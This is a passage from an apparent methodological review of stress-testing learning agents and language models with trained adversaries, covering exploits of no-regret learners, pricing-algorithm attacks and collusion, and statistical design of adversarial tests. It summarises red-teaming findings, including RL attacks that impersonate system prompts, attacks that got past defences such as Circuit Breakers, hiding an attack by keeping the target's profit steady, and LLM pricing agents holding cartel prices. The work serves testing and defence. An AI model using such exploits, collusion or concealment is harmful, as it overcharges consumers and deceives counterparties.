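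Against any no-regret learner, an adversary can earn an average payoff arbitrarily close to V in a long game, provided that none of the learner's actions is redundant in a technical sense. The adversary plays the leader's mixture every round, adjusted slightly so that the intended reply is strictly best. Every other reply then lowers the learner's payoff by a fixed amount, so a no-regret learner can choose such a reply in only a vanishing share of rounds. The adversary needs to know the learner's payoffs but not its algorithm.

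Against a mean-based learner, the adversary can sometimes do much better. Deng and colleagues prove this with the game below, where 0.1 stands in for a small number that depends on γ. The adversary's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Target plays Left | Target plays Mid | Target plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary plays Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Adversary plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

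The adversary gains only when it plays Bottom and the target plays Right, but a leader can't exploit this. If the leader commits to Bottom more than half the time, the target's best reply is Mid, and the leader loses 2. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, the leader averages at most zero when the target plays Right, so V is zero.

Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the target always plays the action with the highest total so far, choosing Left in a tie. (Real mean-based algorithms choose at random when totals are close.) The adversary plays Top for 50 rounds and then Bottom for 50.

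| Rounds | Adversary | Target | Totals for Left, Mid and Right at the end | Adversary earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | Top | Left | 5, −50, 0 | 0 |
| 51–56 | Bottom | Left | −1, −44, 0 | 0 |
| 57–100 | Bottom | Right | −45, 0, 0 | 88 |

In the first half, the adversary earns nothing but puts Mid 50 points behind. In the second half, Mid is the best reply in every round, but it needs all 50 rounds to make up the deficit. Left loses its small lead after a few rounds, and the target switches to Right, which earns the adversary 2 points per round. The adversary averages 0.88 points per round in a game where a leader gets zero.

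The target finished with −1 point, and no single action played in every round would have earned more than zero, so its ordinary regret is at most 1. But its swap regret is 45, and 44 of those points come from the rounds when it played Right and should have played Mid.

A target with low swap regret would have prevented this. Over the rounds in which such a target played Right, the adversary's moves formed some mixture, and Right must have been close to the best reply to that mixture, or the target would have had large swap regret. So in those rounds the adversary earned about what it could have earned as a leader by committing to that mixture, which is at most V. The same holds for the target's other actions, so the adversary's average over the whole game can't stay above V.

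Ordinary no-regret learning gives the same protection if the target has only two actions, because low regret then implies low swap regret. It also protects the target in zero-sum games. The shaper trained by Garcia Segura and colleagues won 0.99 points per round at matching pennies. No opponent could sustain that against a no-regret learner, so PPO doesn't seem to have protected their target.

An opponent who knows an agent's learning rule can still gain a small advantage in zero-sum games. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) uses the example of a goalkeeper who learns from a kicker's record and a kicker who knows the goalkeeper's learning rule. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the kicker's total gain above the value of the game over T rounds grows at least in proportion to √T, even if the goalkeeper's information is noisy. If the total grew only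 at that rate, the average gain per round would shrink toward zero.

Finding the best plan against a mean-based learner can be very hard. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can come within a certain fixed loss per round of the best plan in every general-sum game. This gives a target little protection, because an adversary can use a simpler plan, such as the one above, which switches only once, halfway through.

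### Selling to a bidder that learns

*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) had already described a similar trick in auctions. A seller offers one item per round to a single buyer, whose value for the item changes from round to round. The buyer learns separately what to bid at each value. The paper cites evidence that most advertisers bidding on Bing behave much like no-regret learners.

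In one example, the item is worth 25 cents to the buyer in half the rounds, 50 cents in a quarter of them and a dollar in the rest, for an average of 50 cents. A seller who posts one fixed price can earn at most 25 cents per round, or $300 over 1,200 rounds. The seller could instead accept only bids of one dollar, giving the item away for free in the first 600 rounds and charging the full dollar afterward.

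- At a value of one dollar, the buyer never loses by bidding, so it bids throughout.
- At 50 cents, it gains 50 cents per round in the first half and loses 50 cents per round in the second. The total for bidding stays positive until the very end, so a mean-based buyer keeps paying a dollar for something worth half that.
- At 25 cents, it gains 25 cents per round and then loses 75, so it stops bidding after round 800.

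The seller earns $200 in rounds 601 to 800, when the buyer always bids, and another $200 in the last 400 rounds, when it bids half the time. The total of $400 is a third more than any fixed price would bring. (There are only two possible bids, but the buyer picks one for each of three values, so the two-action guarantee doesn't apply.)

With more options, the seller can earn almost the entire value of the goods, or close to $600 in this example. Each option starts as a bargain and later becomes a bad deal. The seller times these changes so that the buyer purchases in every round and ends with almost no gain. One schedule works for all mean-based buyers in a long enough game, so the seller doesn't have to react to the buyer or know how often each value occurs.

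A buyer could stop the dollar trick by refusing to bid more than the item is worth to it, but the seller can still earn more than it would with the fixed price by lowering the minimum bid over time. In the same example, the seller requires 50 cents for the first 400 rounds and 25 cents from then on, and charges buyers what they bid. When the item is worth one dollar to the buyer, bidding 50 cents gains it 50 cents per round from the start. Bidding 25 cents gains 75 cents per round, but only after round 400, so its total doesn't catch up until round 1,200. The buyer therefore keeps paying 50 cents for 800 rounds in which 25 would have been enough, and the seller earns $350 in all.

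Braverman and colleagues also construct a safer learning rule based on the same idea as swap regret. At each value, the buyer compares its results with what it would have earned by bidding as it does at lower values. In the dollar auction, the buyer with a value of 50 cents would find that it could have stopped at round 800 and kept two thirds of its early gains. Against a buyer using this rule, the seller's average revenue can't stay above that of the best fixed price.

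### Mapping a rival's pricing rule

Other pricing algorithms learn before deployment and then follow a fixed rule. In *Adversarial Competition and Collusion in Algorithmic Markets*, Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye (2023) attacked three such algorithms, which economists and computer scientists had developed to study price competition. Each had trained with Q-learning against a copy of itself. The researchers then fixed each algorithm's pricing rule and gave it a new competitor.

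Two firms sell the same good. In each round, both see the last pair of prices and set new ones, and firm i earns

profit = q_i(p) × (p_i − c_i)

where p is the pair of prices, q_i is the number of customers who buy from firm i, and c_i is its cost per unit, which is zero in the experiments. Prices run from 0 to 1 in 25 steps, so there are 625 possible pairs.

The last pair of prices fully determines the target's next price, so the attacker can learn the target's response to a pair by observing it once. The attacker starts by setting prices at random, then moves to the nearest pair it hasn't tried. This produces a map of the market in which each pair leads to 25 possible next pairs, one for each price the attacker could choose. Building the map took at most 1,753 rounds, which would take about 18 days at one price change every 15 minutes.

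The attacker then searches the map for the loop of prices with the highest average profit, steers the market to it and stays there. The loop may be a single pair of prices that repeats. This strategy is a best response in the long run, and the attacker earned as much as one that knew the target's rule from the start.

| Target | How customers choose | Two copies of the target earn | Attack for own profit: target, attacker | Attack for combined profit: each firm |
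|---|---|---|---|---|
| TES | All buy from the cheaper firm | 0.002 and 0.003 | 0.000, 0.600 | 0.300 |
| KLN | As above, but fewer buy at high prices | 0.091 and 0.091 | 0.000, 0.243 | 0.091 |
| CAL | The cheaper firm gets more customers, but not all | 0.278 and 0.233 | 0.229, 0.363 | 0.255 |

The attacker found a state in which TES charged a high price and the attacker took every customer by charging slightly less. TES kept its price high because it had learned its pricing rule by playing against a copy of itself and was no longer learning.

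### Retraining and the attacker's answers to it

Rocher and colleagues expected a firm under attack to notice a drastic fall in profit and change its algorithm. In the experiments, only KLN's profit fell drastically from what it earned against a copy of itself. CAL's profit fell by about a tenth, and TES had almost no profit to lose.

The researchers tested this defence over five cycles. In each cycle, the target retrained against the attacker, and the attacker then mapped the target's new rule. Retraining helped KLN and CAL recover some of their profit, but the attacker profited again each time it mapped the new rule. Both firms' profits tended to fall over the cycles, and in the TES market they reached zero. Retraining therefore limited the attacker's long-run gains but did not make the target more profitable.

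The attacker can try to avoid this contest by giving the target no reason to retrain. One way is to maximise the two firms' combined profit, which Rocher and colleagues call adversarial collusion. They report that both firms earn more this way than they would in competition. But two copies of KLN already earned 0.091 each without an attacker, and two copies of CAL earned 0.511 together, about the same as the 0.510 under the attack. The attacker created new collusion only with TES.

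An attacker can also hide its attack by keeping the target's profit within 0.04 of its earlier level. The attacker gave up little profit by doing this. It still earned 0.600 against TES and 0.360 against CAL, though its profit against KLN fell from 0.243 to 0.186. A firm that watches only its own profit would probably miss such an attack.

A target could also make its rule harder to map. If it reacted to the last two rounds instead of one, the attacker would face about 390,000 situations instead of 625. If it varied its prices randomly, the attacker would have to observe each situation many times. Either change would slow this method, but an attacker could switch to an approximate method, such as the neural networks used against people and language models.

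In one market, adding competitors protected consumers against collusion but did little to prevent exploitation. With two copies of TES and one attacker, each firm earned only 0.020 to 0.044 when the attacker sought combined profit, but the attacker still earned 0.280 when it sought its own profit.

### Pricing agents that adapt during play

An attacker that knows everything about a rival's fixed policy is a worst case. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) studies what happens when both firms choose sensible strategies and can adapt as they play. Each strategy combines a pretrained pricing policy with a rule for changing it, such as a learning rate.

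The researchers first sorted the pretrained policies by how well each did with its training partner and against a computed best response, which is in effect a trained adversary. "Colluding" policies kept prices high with their partner but lost heavily to the best response, while "robustly colluding" ones did well in both cases. The researchers then gave the policies different learning rates, had the resulting strategies play one another for 10,000 rounds, and treated the choice of strategy as a separate game.

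Let σ* be an equilibrium mixture of strategies in this larger game. Each strategy m gets a score that the researchers call NE-regret:

NE-regret(m) = u(σ*, σ*) − u(m, σ*)

The function u gives the average payoff to its first argument against its second. A strategy with high NE-regret would do badly in a market where everyone else plays the equilibrium, either because others exploit it or because it fails to cooperate. Each payoff comes from a full simulated game, so NE-regret accounts for the opponent's reactions, unlike the regret used in no-regret learning.

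The researchers also drew a best-response graph, which shows how well each strategy responds to every other. If strategy A earns 90 against B and the best reply in the set earns 100, A scores 0.9 against B. The graph shows the sum of these scores over many samples of the policies.

When the firms had equal costs, one equilibrium for the Q-learning agents was for both firms to pair a colluding policy with the fastest learning rate. They then earned about 70 percent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would make. These policies would have failed a test in which they were frozen, because a best response exploits them badly. With fast learning, they could change before an opponent took much. Robustly colluding policies usually did better with slow learning, because adapting could spoil a policy that was already good.

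When one firm had lower costs, collusion broke down. The lower-cost firm did best with a competitive policy that hardly changed, and the other firm could not get it to keep prices high. An earlier study had found high levels of collusion with an even larger cost difference, but both firms in that study used the same algorithm and settings. Letting each firm choose its own strategy removed much of that collusion.

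Luo and colleagues ran a smaller test with GPT-5 mini, over 50 rounds and with four possible prices. Instead of training the model, they put a history of earlier play into its prompt. Without a history, it usually set the competitive price. Two versions earned nearly as much as a perfect cartel when they played themselves or each other. One had seen games against a robustly colluding Q-learner and got no strategic advice. The other had seen games against tit-for-tat, and its prompt suggested predicting the other firm's strategy and responding to it. The advice also mattered, since a version with the same Q-learner history and a warning about a best-responding opponent earned much less on average. Against some opponents, the version that had seen tit-for-tat could restore high prices after a long period of competition by repeatedly trying them until the other firm followed.

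Low NE-regret doesn't make a strategy safe from a trained adversary, because the score covers only opponents in the set under study. None of the ten Q-learning strategies began by building a model of its rival's behavior. Adding such an attacker to the set and recomputing the equilibrium would show whether fast learning protects a colluding policy from an opponent that has already modeled it.

### When consumers pay

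In the TES market, the attacker gained 0.600 and the target lost 0.002, so nearly all the money came from customers. Rocher and colleagues illustrate the results with a market for a prescription drug that costs €1 to supply and has 100 buyers, who will pay any price in the range. If both firms priced at cost, each buyer would pay €1. The attacker raises this to €16, while the target charges €21 and sells nothing. When the attacker shares the profit, both firms charge €16, so the buyers are no better off.

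A tester who measured only the target's losses would find nothing wrong in either case, and in the shared-profit case the target even gains. Measuring the adversary's profit would show that it had gained, but not at whose expense. The test also has to record the price customers pay and how many of them still buy.

The effect on consumers depends on the market and on what the attack is compared with. In an example based on KLN, where firms sell access to scientific articles at no cost to themselves, 52 of 100 potential readers buy at €12 when the attacker keeps all the profit, and 76 buy at €6 when it shares. Sharing is better for readers, but they would probably pay about €6 without any attacker, because two copies of KLN would earn the same as under the shared-profit attack.

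In a University of Oxford statement (2023), Rocher warned that sophisticated algorithms can "manipulate weaker algorithms and collude together to increase prices for everyone". Choosing pricing agents by their test scores could also raise prices, without any intent to manipulate. In the test with GPT-5 mini, the versions with the highest average payoff and the lowest NE-regret also kept prices near the cartel level, so a company that chose its pricing agent by those scores would choose one that overcharges customers.

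Competition law may not cover such cases. Rocher and colleagues note that European courts give firms considerable freedom to set prices independently, and that American officials have suggested algorithmic collusion is legal without an agreement. The owner of a manipulated algorithm has not agreed to anything. Rocher and colleagues propose that regulators consider restricting algorithms that maximise shared profit, for instance by presuming them unlawful unless the firm can show otherwise. That rule would not cover an attacker that maximises only its own profit, although the drug buyers pay €16 in both cases.

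## Design choices that make a test informative

The trained opponents described so far had different aims, tools and limits, so their scores are hard to compare directly. The table summarizes seven of the studies. Its last column shows the number of adversaries researchers trained against each target, not the number of games a finished adversary played.

| Study | Target | Access to the target | How the adversary improved | Objective | Main limit | Baseline | Training runs per target |
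|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foster | Six language models | Sampled choices | Best single action on half the replies | Own payoff | One action per prompt version | Equilibrium payoff | No training |
| Dezfouli and colleagues | People | Learner model | Deep Q-learning or A2C | Chosen action, errors, own profit or equal earnings | 25 rewards per side (bandit task) | Even choice, random order or random trustee | One tested on people, the best of 162 versions (bandit task) |
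| Zhang and colleagues | Four language models | Learner model | Deep Q-learning | Chosen action, own profit or equal earnings | 25 rewards per planet (bandit task) | Random rewards or random trustee | No repeats reported |
| Wang and colleagues | Six language models | Game outcomes | Prompt search | Own profit | Fixed format for offers, any message | Same opponent before the search | Not reported |
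| Piche and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-5 nano, eight Advantage Alignment agents | Game outcomes | Fine-tuning | Own points | Rules of the game, any message | The adversary's own early play | Three, one, and apparently one per agent |
| Garcia Segura and colleagues | A small model that keeps learning | Results across episodes | PPO over five episodes | Own points | Moves only, no messages | Two naive learners | Five |
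| Rocher and colleagues | Three fixed pricing algorithms | Prices | Map of responses, then a search for the best loop | Own or combined profit | 25 price steps | Two copies of the target | No training |

### The adversary's objective

Training finds only weaknesses that the adversary is rewarded for exploiting. An adversary trained to maximize its own profit misses tricks that hurt the target but don't increase that profit, such as lying in every round to a trusting tit-for-tat player in Trust-and-Split. One rewarded for the target's losses may learn attacks that no self-interested counterparty would use.

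If an adversary is trained to make the target take a particular action, it can succeed almost every time without reducing the target's reward, as happened when Zhang and colleagues steered models' choices between two equally rewarding planets. The same success rate would be worrying if the action lost the target money, for example if a shop steered a purchasing agent towards an overpriced product. A tester who trains an adversary this way therefore has to work out separately how much the action reduces the target's reward.

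Whatever the training objective, in any game with payoffs the tester can record the adversary's earnings, the target's earnings and their total without extra work. In a pricing test, the tester can also record what customers paid.

Payoffs are also harder to fake than a judge's score. *Adversarial Stress Testing of Role-Playing Language Agents using Multi-Agent Evaluation* (Shouqi, Nazly and colleagues, 2026) tested models in roles such as financial adviser, using six scripted lines of attack and an automatic judge. The judge counts phrases such as "to be honest" as dropping the role and lowers the model's score. The attacker did not train on this score, but an adversary that did could do well by getting the target to use these harmless phrases.

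### Limits on the adversary

If the adversary controls the rewards, a tester can check before training whether the adversary's budget is tight enough by calculating what a simple fixed reward schedule would score under it. If that score is already close to the maximum, the game can show little about what training adds.

For adversaries that write messages, the important decision is whether to allow false claims about the rules. If nothing forbids them, optimisation tends to produce them, as it did for Wang and colleagues. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports the same behaviour in computer security, where an adversary trained by reinforcement learning got past several defences mostly by impersonating system-level prompts.

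False claims make bargaining skill harder to measure, but forbidding them altogether would hide a real danger, since a dishonest counterparty can make them too. It is more informative to train separate adversaries under different rules and compare what they earn:

- offers only, with no text
- offers and text, but no false statements about the rules, the scoring or the software
- offers and any text at all

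The difference between the last two conditions would be roughly the value of lying about the game. The middle condition is the hardest to enforce, because a person or program has to check the messages. In Trust-and-Split, ordinary software could do much of this, since it has access to both hands and which one wins. In open-ended haggling, the tester would probably need a second language model as a filter, and the adversary might learn to get around it.

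The rules also have to cover invalid moves. Wang and colleagues say they excluded episodes in which a player's output did not contain a valid action, although according to their appendix, invalid offers in the bargaining game were automatically rejected. The choice can change which attack scores highest. Suppose one opponent earns 60 points per game in half its games and confuses the target so badly in the other half that the target's replies are unusable. It averages 60 if the tester drops those games, but 30 if they count as failed deals worth zero points.

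Excluding replies can also remove the hardest decisions from the results. When Foster first ran Qwen3.8 with reasoning, 285 of its 3,024 game replies hit the length limit, nearly all of them in the games with the higher prizes. After Foster doubled the limit, only 7 of 8,648 replies hit it. Had Foster kept the old limit and discarded the unfinished replies, the results would have mainly covered the problems Qwen3.8 could solve quickly.

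### Access to the target

Access to the target can differ between training and play. The prompt search used by Wang and colleagues received only the final scores, but the opponent read everything the target wrote during a game.

An adversary that learns only from outcomes has about the same information as a real counterparty. It learns slowly, though, because one number at the end of a game doesn't show which sentence worked. If the adversary fails, the cause may be poor feedback rather than a strong target.

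A learner model makes it easy for the adversary to practice, but the final score has to come from the real target, because the score against the model is likely to be too high, as Dezfouli and colleagues found with people.

A tester with internal access to a model can sometimes avoid sampling. Foster estimated choice frequencies from 120 replies per decision problem for the commercial models, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and from 480 for the open-weight models, with a margin of 4.5 points. When an open-weight model has to answer immediately with a single letter, a tester could instead read the exact probability of each letter from the model's output. This is less simple when the model reasons first, because its choice then depends on the reasoning it happens to write.

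Giving the attacker more access makes a test harder but less realistic. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tests web-browsing agents against an attacker that controls a pop-up and the appearance of its own pages but can't change the user's task, the agent's prompt or the defence. While searching for an attack that works, the attacker also receives feedback such as the defence's explanations or the agent's full responses, which the owner of a malicious website would rarely see. Reporting what the attacker can control and see lets readers judge how much of the result would apply to an attacker without inside access.

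### Effort

A weak adversary makes the target look stronger than it is. If Piche and colleagues had stopped training their adversary after 2,000 games instead of continuing past 3,200, they would have reported that GPT-OSS-120B won.

The training curve, which plots the adversary's score against the number of games, helps show whether the adversary was trained for long enough. If the curve is still rising at the end, as it was against GPT-5 nano, more training would probably have raised the score further. A flat curve suggests that the adversary has finished learning, but the adversary may also be stuck, or its training may have broken down. When Piche and colleagues tried to train Olmo3 7B by Advantage Alignment with the settings they had used for Qwen, all three runs broke down after roughly 400 steps and the model began to produce malformed text. If this happened to an adversary, its low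 score would not be evidence about the target, so a tester should read some of the games from late in training.

Security researchers have reached similar conclusions about attacker effort. *The Attacker Moves Second* argues that nobody should call a defence robust if it has faced only a fixed set of attacks. It reports that an attack trained by reinforcement learning succeeded every time on a standard set of harmful requests against one such defence, Circuit Breakers. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* cites another group that got past all eight defences it examined. These attacks either made a model break a rule or failed, so the results don't show how much extra profit a longer search would bring in a bargaining game.

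The web-agent benchmark limits its adaptive attacker to ten rounds of queries. This cap is reasonable if real attackers face a similar limit. A marketplace might block a customer after ten strange negotiations, for example, but someone with a copy of the same model could practice in private for as long as they liked. Test reports should state the number of games, the model used as the adversary and the cost, because a score of 40 after 50 games is more alarming than the same score after 50,000.

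### How a search overstates its winner

A search that tries many candidates and keeps the best one tends to pick a candidate that was lucky. Suppose it tries 60 sets of instructions that are all equally good and plays 20 episodes with each, and that scores vary from episode to episode with a standard deviation of 10. The average for each candidate then has a standard error of 10/√20, or about 2.24. The highest of 60 such averages lies, on average, 2.32 standard errors above the true value if the errors are independent and roughly normal:

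expected overstatement ≈ 2.32 × 10/√20 ≈ 5.2

The winner is no better than the other 59, but it looks 5.2 units better than it is. A tester could mistake this gap for successful optimisation.

Trying fewer candidates reduces the error only slowly. With 12 candidates it is still about 3.6, which is the more relevant figure for the published search of Wang and colleagues, because that search picks its winner from the 12 candidates of the last round. Playing four times as many episodes with each of the 60 candidates halves the error to 2.6, but requires 3,600 extra episodes. Playing 20 fresh episodes with the winner alone removes the error, because luck in the old episodes has no effect on the new ones. Wang and colleagues did this, and Foster got the same protection by splitting the replies.

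Testing each candidate on too few episodes exaggerates the winner's score and can also lead the search to choose a weaker attack. Fresh episodes correct only the score. Suppose the true values of the 60 candidates have a standard deviation of 2.24, the same as the standard error. Half of the winner's apparent lead is then luck. Its true value is about 3.7 units above the average candidate, while the best candidate is about 5.2 above. With 80 episodes per candidate, the winner's true value would be about 4.6 units above average.

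With a learner model, it is easy to simulate enough episodes that luck adds very little to the winning adversary's score. Dezfouli and colleagues simulated many sessions with each version of their bandit adversary. If those sessions varied as much as real people's sessions under RaCaS, luck would have added at most about one percentage point to the score of the highest-scoring version.

Fresh episodes work only if the target stays the same. If it learns from each game, or its developers fix weaknesses as they notice them, the extra games also give it time to improve. Lyu and Xu (2026), in *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent*, study a player who tries out strategies in practice games and then picks one for the next game. A strategy that wins every practice game can still fail in the next game, because the opponent can change after the last practice result. They prove that no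 rule for stopping practice is reliable if the opponent can predict when the player will stop. Their solution is to keep practicing until the evidence passes a secret, randomly chosen threshold.

This protection is expensive. Let q be the win probability that the player wants, Δ the amount by which the strategy exceeds it at the start, and ε the acceptable chance of picking a strategy that has fallen below q. The number of practice games needed is proportional to

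q(1 − q)/Δ² × ln(1/ε) if the opponent never changes

q(1 − q)/Δ² × 1/ε if it might

For q = 0.6, Δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.05, these expressions equal about 18 and 120. Both omit constant factors, so they indicate the scale rather than exact numbers of games. Lyu and Xu also show that the strategy's advantage must last throughout the practice. In this example, its win probability could fall by no more than about 0.2 percentage points per game, again omitting constants. If the target adapted faster, nobody could reliably confirm by practice that an attack still works.

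### Variation between training runs

Twenty fresh episodes measure one finished adversary accurately. They don't show what a second search, with different random choices, would have found. If the tester trains R adversaries and plays n fresh episodes with each, the standard error of the overall average is

√( s_run²/R + s_ep²/(R × n) )

where s_ep is the standard deviation between episodes and s_run is the standard deviation between the true averages of different adversaries.

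Suppose the standard deviation of scores is s_ep = 10 between episodes with the same adversary and s_run = 5 between adversaries from separate searches. With one adversary and 20 episodes, a tester who accounts only for variation between episodes will calculate a standard error of 2.2, but the correct figure is 5.5. A million more episodes would only reduce it to about 5. Using five adversaries for four episodes each reduces it to 3.2 with the same total of 20 episodes, but requires five searches instead of one.

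Wang and colleagues don't report how many searches they ran against each target, so nobody can tell whether a difference of a few points between two targets comes from the targets themselves or from a luckier search against one of them.

Results can differ widely between runs. Piche and colleagues' eight Advantage Alignment agents played themselves for 256 games each, and their average scores had a standard deviation of 8.5 points, mainly because two of the agents had turned greedy. The standard error of the overall mean is therefore about 8.5/√8, or 3.0 points, and it would stay about that large even if the same eight agents played more games.

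A few runs can miss an occasional failure. If a method fails in one run out of four, three runs will all succeed 42 percent of the time, and eight will 10 percent of the time. Piche and colleagues also trained agents without the saved earlier opponents, using three runs, and got 42.12 points with a standard deviation of only 0.45. Three good runs are weak evidence that this version rarely fails, even though it looks more stable than the full method.

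The same arithmetic applies to attacks. Even if all three adversaries trained against GPT-OSS-120B succeeded, the 95 percent lower confidence limit on the method's success rate would be only 37 percent. For the single successful run against GPT-5 nano, it would be 5 percent. If each Advantage Alignment agent faced just one adversary, a low score could mean either that the agent was robust or that the adversary's training went badly. Training three or four adversaries against each of two or three agents would separate these explanations.

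Whether to report the best training run or the average depends on the purpose. The best run, replayed on fresh episodes, gives a stronger lower bound than the average on how much an opponent could take from the agent. The average and spread across runs show what someone who trains only one adversary should expect.

Prompt wording is another source of variation. For the 1,440 replies that Foster collected from Gemma 4 as the row player at the lowest prize, the usual formula gives a margin of error of 2.6 percentage points. But Gemma 4 always chose the first option listed, so its replies to any one of the 12 versions of the prompt were identical. If the versions were a random sample of possible wordings, the margin would be closer to 28 points. Foster's statistical tests for the game therefore group the replies to each version instead of treating them as independent observations.

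### Baselines

A trained adversary's score means little without the score of something simpler, and each baseline answers a different question.

- *Random opponent.* This measures how the target behaves when nobody is trying to exploit it. Beating it is easy, so a large gain over it doesn't prove that training was necessary.
- *Scripted opponent.* A sensible script shows what a person could achieve with an afternoon's thought. Several are better than one. Shouqi and colleagues found that robustness scores were 0.17 to 0.20 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the attacker used several scripted strategies instead of one.
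- *The same opponent before optimisation.* The gain over this opponent is the effect of the search, provided that both may use the same tactics.
- *An adversary trained on another target.* If it does as well as the one trained on this target, the weakness is a general one. If it does much worse, the training has found something specific.

The last comparison is rare in tests with language models, although it takes little extra work. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* includes it as a transfer setting, in which the attacker takes pages optimised against one agent and uses them on another without further queries. Wang and colleagues had six optimised attackers in each game, so trying each on the other five targets would have required 30 new pairings, or 600 episodes per game at 20 episodes per pairing, and no new searches.

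A counterparty can learn to exploit a general weakness without access to the particular agent it will meet, because it can practice on any similar one. Foster points out that experience with one deployed agent could help an opponent against others that run on the same model with similar prompts.

Simple opponents can't always be scripted. Piche and colleagues could script fixed cooperators and defectors for the prisoner's dilemma, but Trust-and-Split requires conversation, so they had to train the simple opponents too. Because those opponents vary between training runs, they need several runs of their own.

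### Calibration

A tester can try a method on targets with known weaknesses before trusting it on an unfamiliar one. Dezfouli and colleagues did this with simulated Q-learners. Their adversary had no information about the learning rule, yet it did slightly better than the schedule Dan and Loewenstein designed with knowledge of the rule. The method can therefore find at least this kind of weakness without information about the rule.

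With language models, the tester can plant a weakness, such as a line in the target's instructions telling it to accept any offer of at least 10 points if the other side mentions an audit. The tester then runs the search as usual and checks whether it finds the weakness. If it does so in seven of ten runs, a single run would miss a similar weakness 30 percent of the time, and three runs would all miss it about 3 percent of the time. These numbers apply to real weaknesses only if the real ones are about as hard to find, so it makes sense to plant several of varying difficulty.

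Safe targets help catch the opposite error, which is measuring a weakness that doesn't exist. In the ultimatum game of Wang and colleagues, a simple program that rejects any split giving it less than 50 of the 100 points limits every opponent to a surplus of 20. If the measured surplus is higher, the scoring is faulty. Targets that play at random, like the random rock-paper-scissors player, help identify adversaries that win by luck.

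In Trust-and-Split, Piche and colleagues already had two kinds of suitable target: trained cooperators and agents that always demand all the coins. The cooperators earned 17.5 points per round against defectors, who earned 50.6. An adversary trained against frozen cooperators should therefore earn at least 50.6 per round, and if it doesn't, its training is too weak. No adversary can average more than 27.5 against a target that always demands all the coins.

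A test's designers should also calculate how much error to expect from sampling noise alone. Foster told models which probabilities to use and collected 120 replies for each. With that sample size, even a perfect player would have been off by about 2.5 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5 was off by 16.8 points without the randomiser and 2.1 with it, so its error with the randomiser was no larger than sampling noise would be expected to produce.

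### The target's instructions, memory and horizon

A test measures how a model plays under a particular prompt, which may not include an instruction to win. Foster listed the possible earnings but didn't tell the models to maximise their own. In a sample of 20 replies from Claude Haiku 5.5 as the column player, ten chose Left because it gave the two players more in total. An opponent can profit from that choice, but it's a mistake only if Haiku was supposed to maximise its own earnings. Wang and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by telling every player to maximise its own payoff.

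The target may also recognise the game, and may then repeat what it has read instead of playing as it would in an ordinary deal. Two of the 20 Gemini replies that Foster read mentioned the 2001 article that the game came from. Zhang and colleagues' prompt used the name "Trust Game", which appears in many published experiments. Piche and colleagues tried to keep models from recognising the prisoner's dilemma by removing the name and calling the two actions A and B.

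Relabeling the actions in a game can introduce a new bias, because a model may prefer some labels to others. When Nemotron had to answer Foster's game immediately, it chose an action 48 percentage points more often when the action was labeled Z than when it was labeled W. A tester who used only one pair of letters could have mistaken this preference for a strategic weakness. Rotating the labels and their order prevents that mistake.

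An agent's weakness can depend on whether it can see its earlier choices. In Foster's task with stated probabilities, Gemma 4 always picked the more likely letter when it reasoned without seeing them. When it could see them, it balanced its choices to match the stated probabilities. Asked to choose a letter one third of the time, it chose that letter exactly three times in ten in 44 of 48 sequences, whereas independent draws would do so in about 12. An opponent who kept count could often predict the last few choices. Testing without memory would miss this pattern, but testing with memory would be misleading if the deployed agent kept no record of its choices.

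Zhang and colleagues also told the investor that there would be ten rounds and required it to answer with a single number. The known end gives both sides a reason to stop cooperating, but a model that can give only a number can't work that out in writing. Many business relationships have no fixed end. Against a tit-for-tat player with the payoffs used earlier (3, 1, 5 and 0), a profit-seeking adversary has no reason to defect if each round is at least two-thirds likely to be followed by another. An exploit that works only in the last of ten rounds might therefore be irrelevant to a permanent supplier.

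Piche and colleagues found no practical difference between training with a fixed number of rounds and with a random number. But cheating in the last round adds very little to the total payoff in their games, so the result may not hold in games such as the trust game, where a trustee can keep the entire last investment.

### A reporting checklist

- **Target:** model version, full instructions, tools, memory, reasoning setting, number of rounds, and whether it knows when the game ends
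- **Adversary:** starting model or algorithm, objective, and what it could observe in training and in play
- **Limits:** budgets, permitted messages, the treatment of false claims about the rules, and the number and handling of invalid episodes
- **Effort:** training curve, candidates tried, episodes per candidate, queries to the target, and cost
- **Final score:** fresh episodes only, with the earnings of both players and anyone else who pays
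- **Uncertainty:** number of training runs, the result of each, and separate figures for variation between episodes, runs and prompt wordings
- **Baselines:** random, scripted and unoptimised opponents, and an adversary trained on another target
- **Calibration:** results on at least one target with a known weakness and one known to be safe

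## What a successful or a failed attack shows

Even a test that meets every item on this checklist measures only what its particular adversaries earned. A successful attack is strong evidence that the target can be exploited, but a failure may reflect the adversary's limits more than the target's robustness.

### Why success and failure are unequal evidence

No adversary can earn more against a target than the best response does. If π is the target, b(π) its best response, φ the trained adversary and v the reference value, then

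u(φ, π) − v ≤ u(b(π), π) − v

The adversary's gain over the reference is a lower bound on the target's exploitability, apart from sampling error. If an adversary earns 60 points and the reference is 20, the target's exploitability is at least 40.

If the adversary earns only 20, the lower bound is zero. The target may be hard to exploit, or the adversary may have trained too briefly, had the wrong objective or never tried the right move. The same uncertainty applies to Piche and colleagues' agents, whose adversary learned to cooperate with them.

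A successful attack shows a weakness in the agent regardless of the adversary's skill, because others can replay it. The result holds only for the tested conditions, including the model version, its instructions and the rules of the game.

A low score for the target does not always mean the attack succeeded. In games where players must cooperate to gain anything, an adversary rewarded for the target's losses can withhold its cooperation. In a coin-collecting game in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), such an adversary collected no coins, and every target scored zero. A perfect player would have scored zero too, so the attack revealed no weakness. Two other attacks, designed to avoid sabotage, found weaknesses in the same kind of fixed policy. Comparing the target's score with its security value prevents evaluators from mistaking sabotage for a weakness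 in the target, because no change to the target can guarantee it a higher score than that value.

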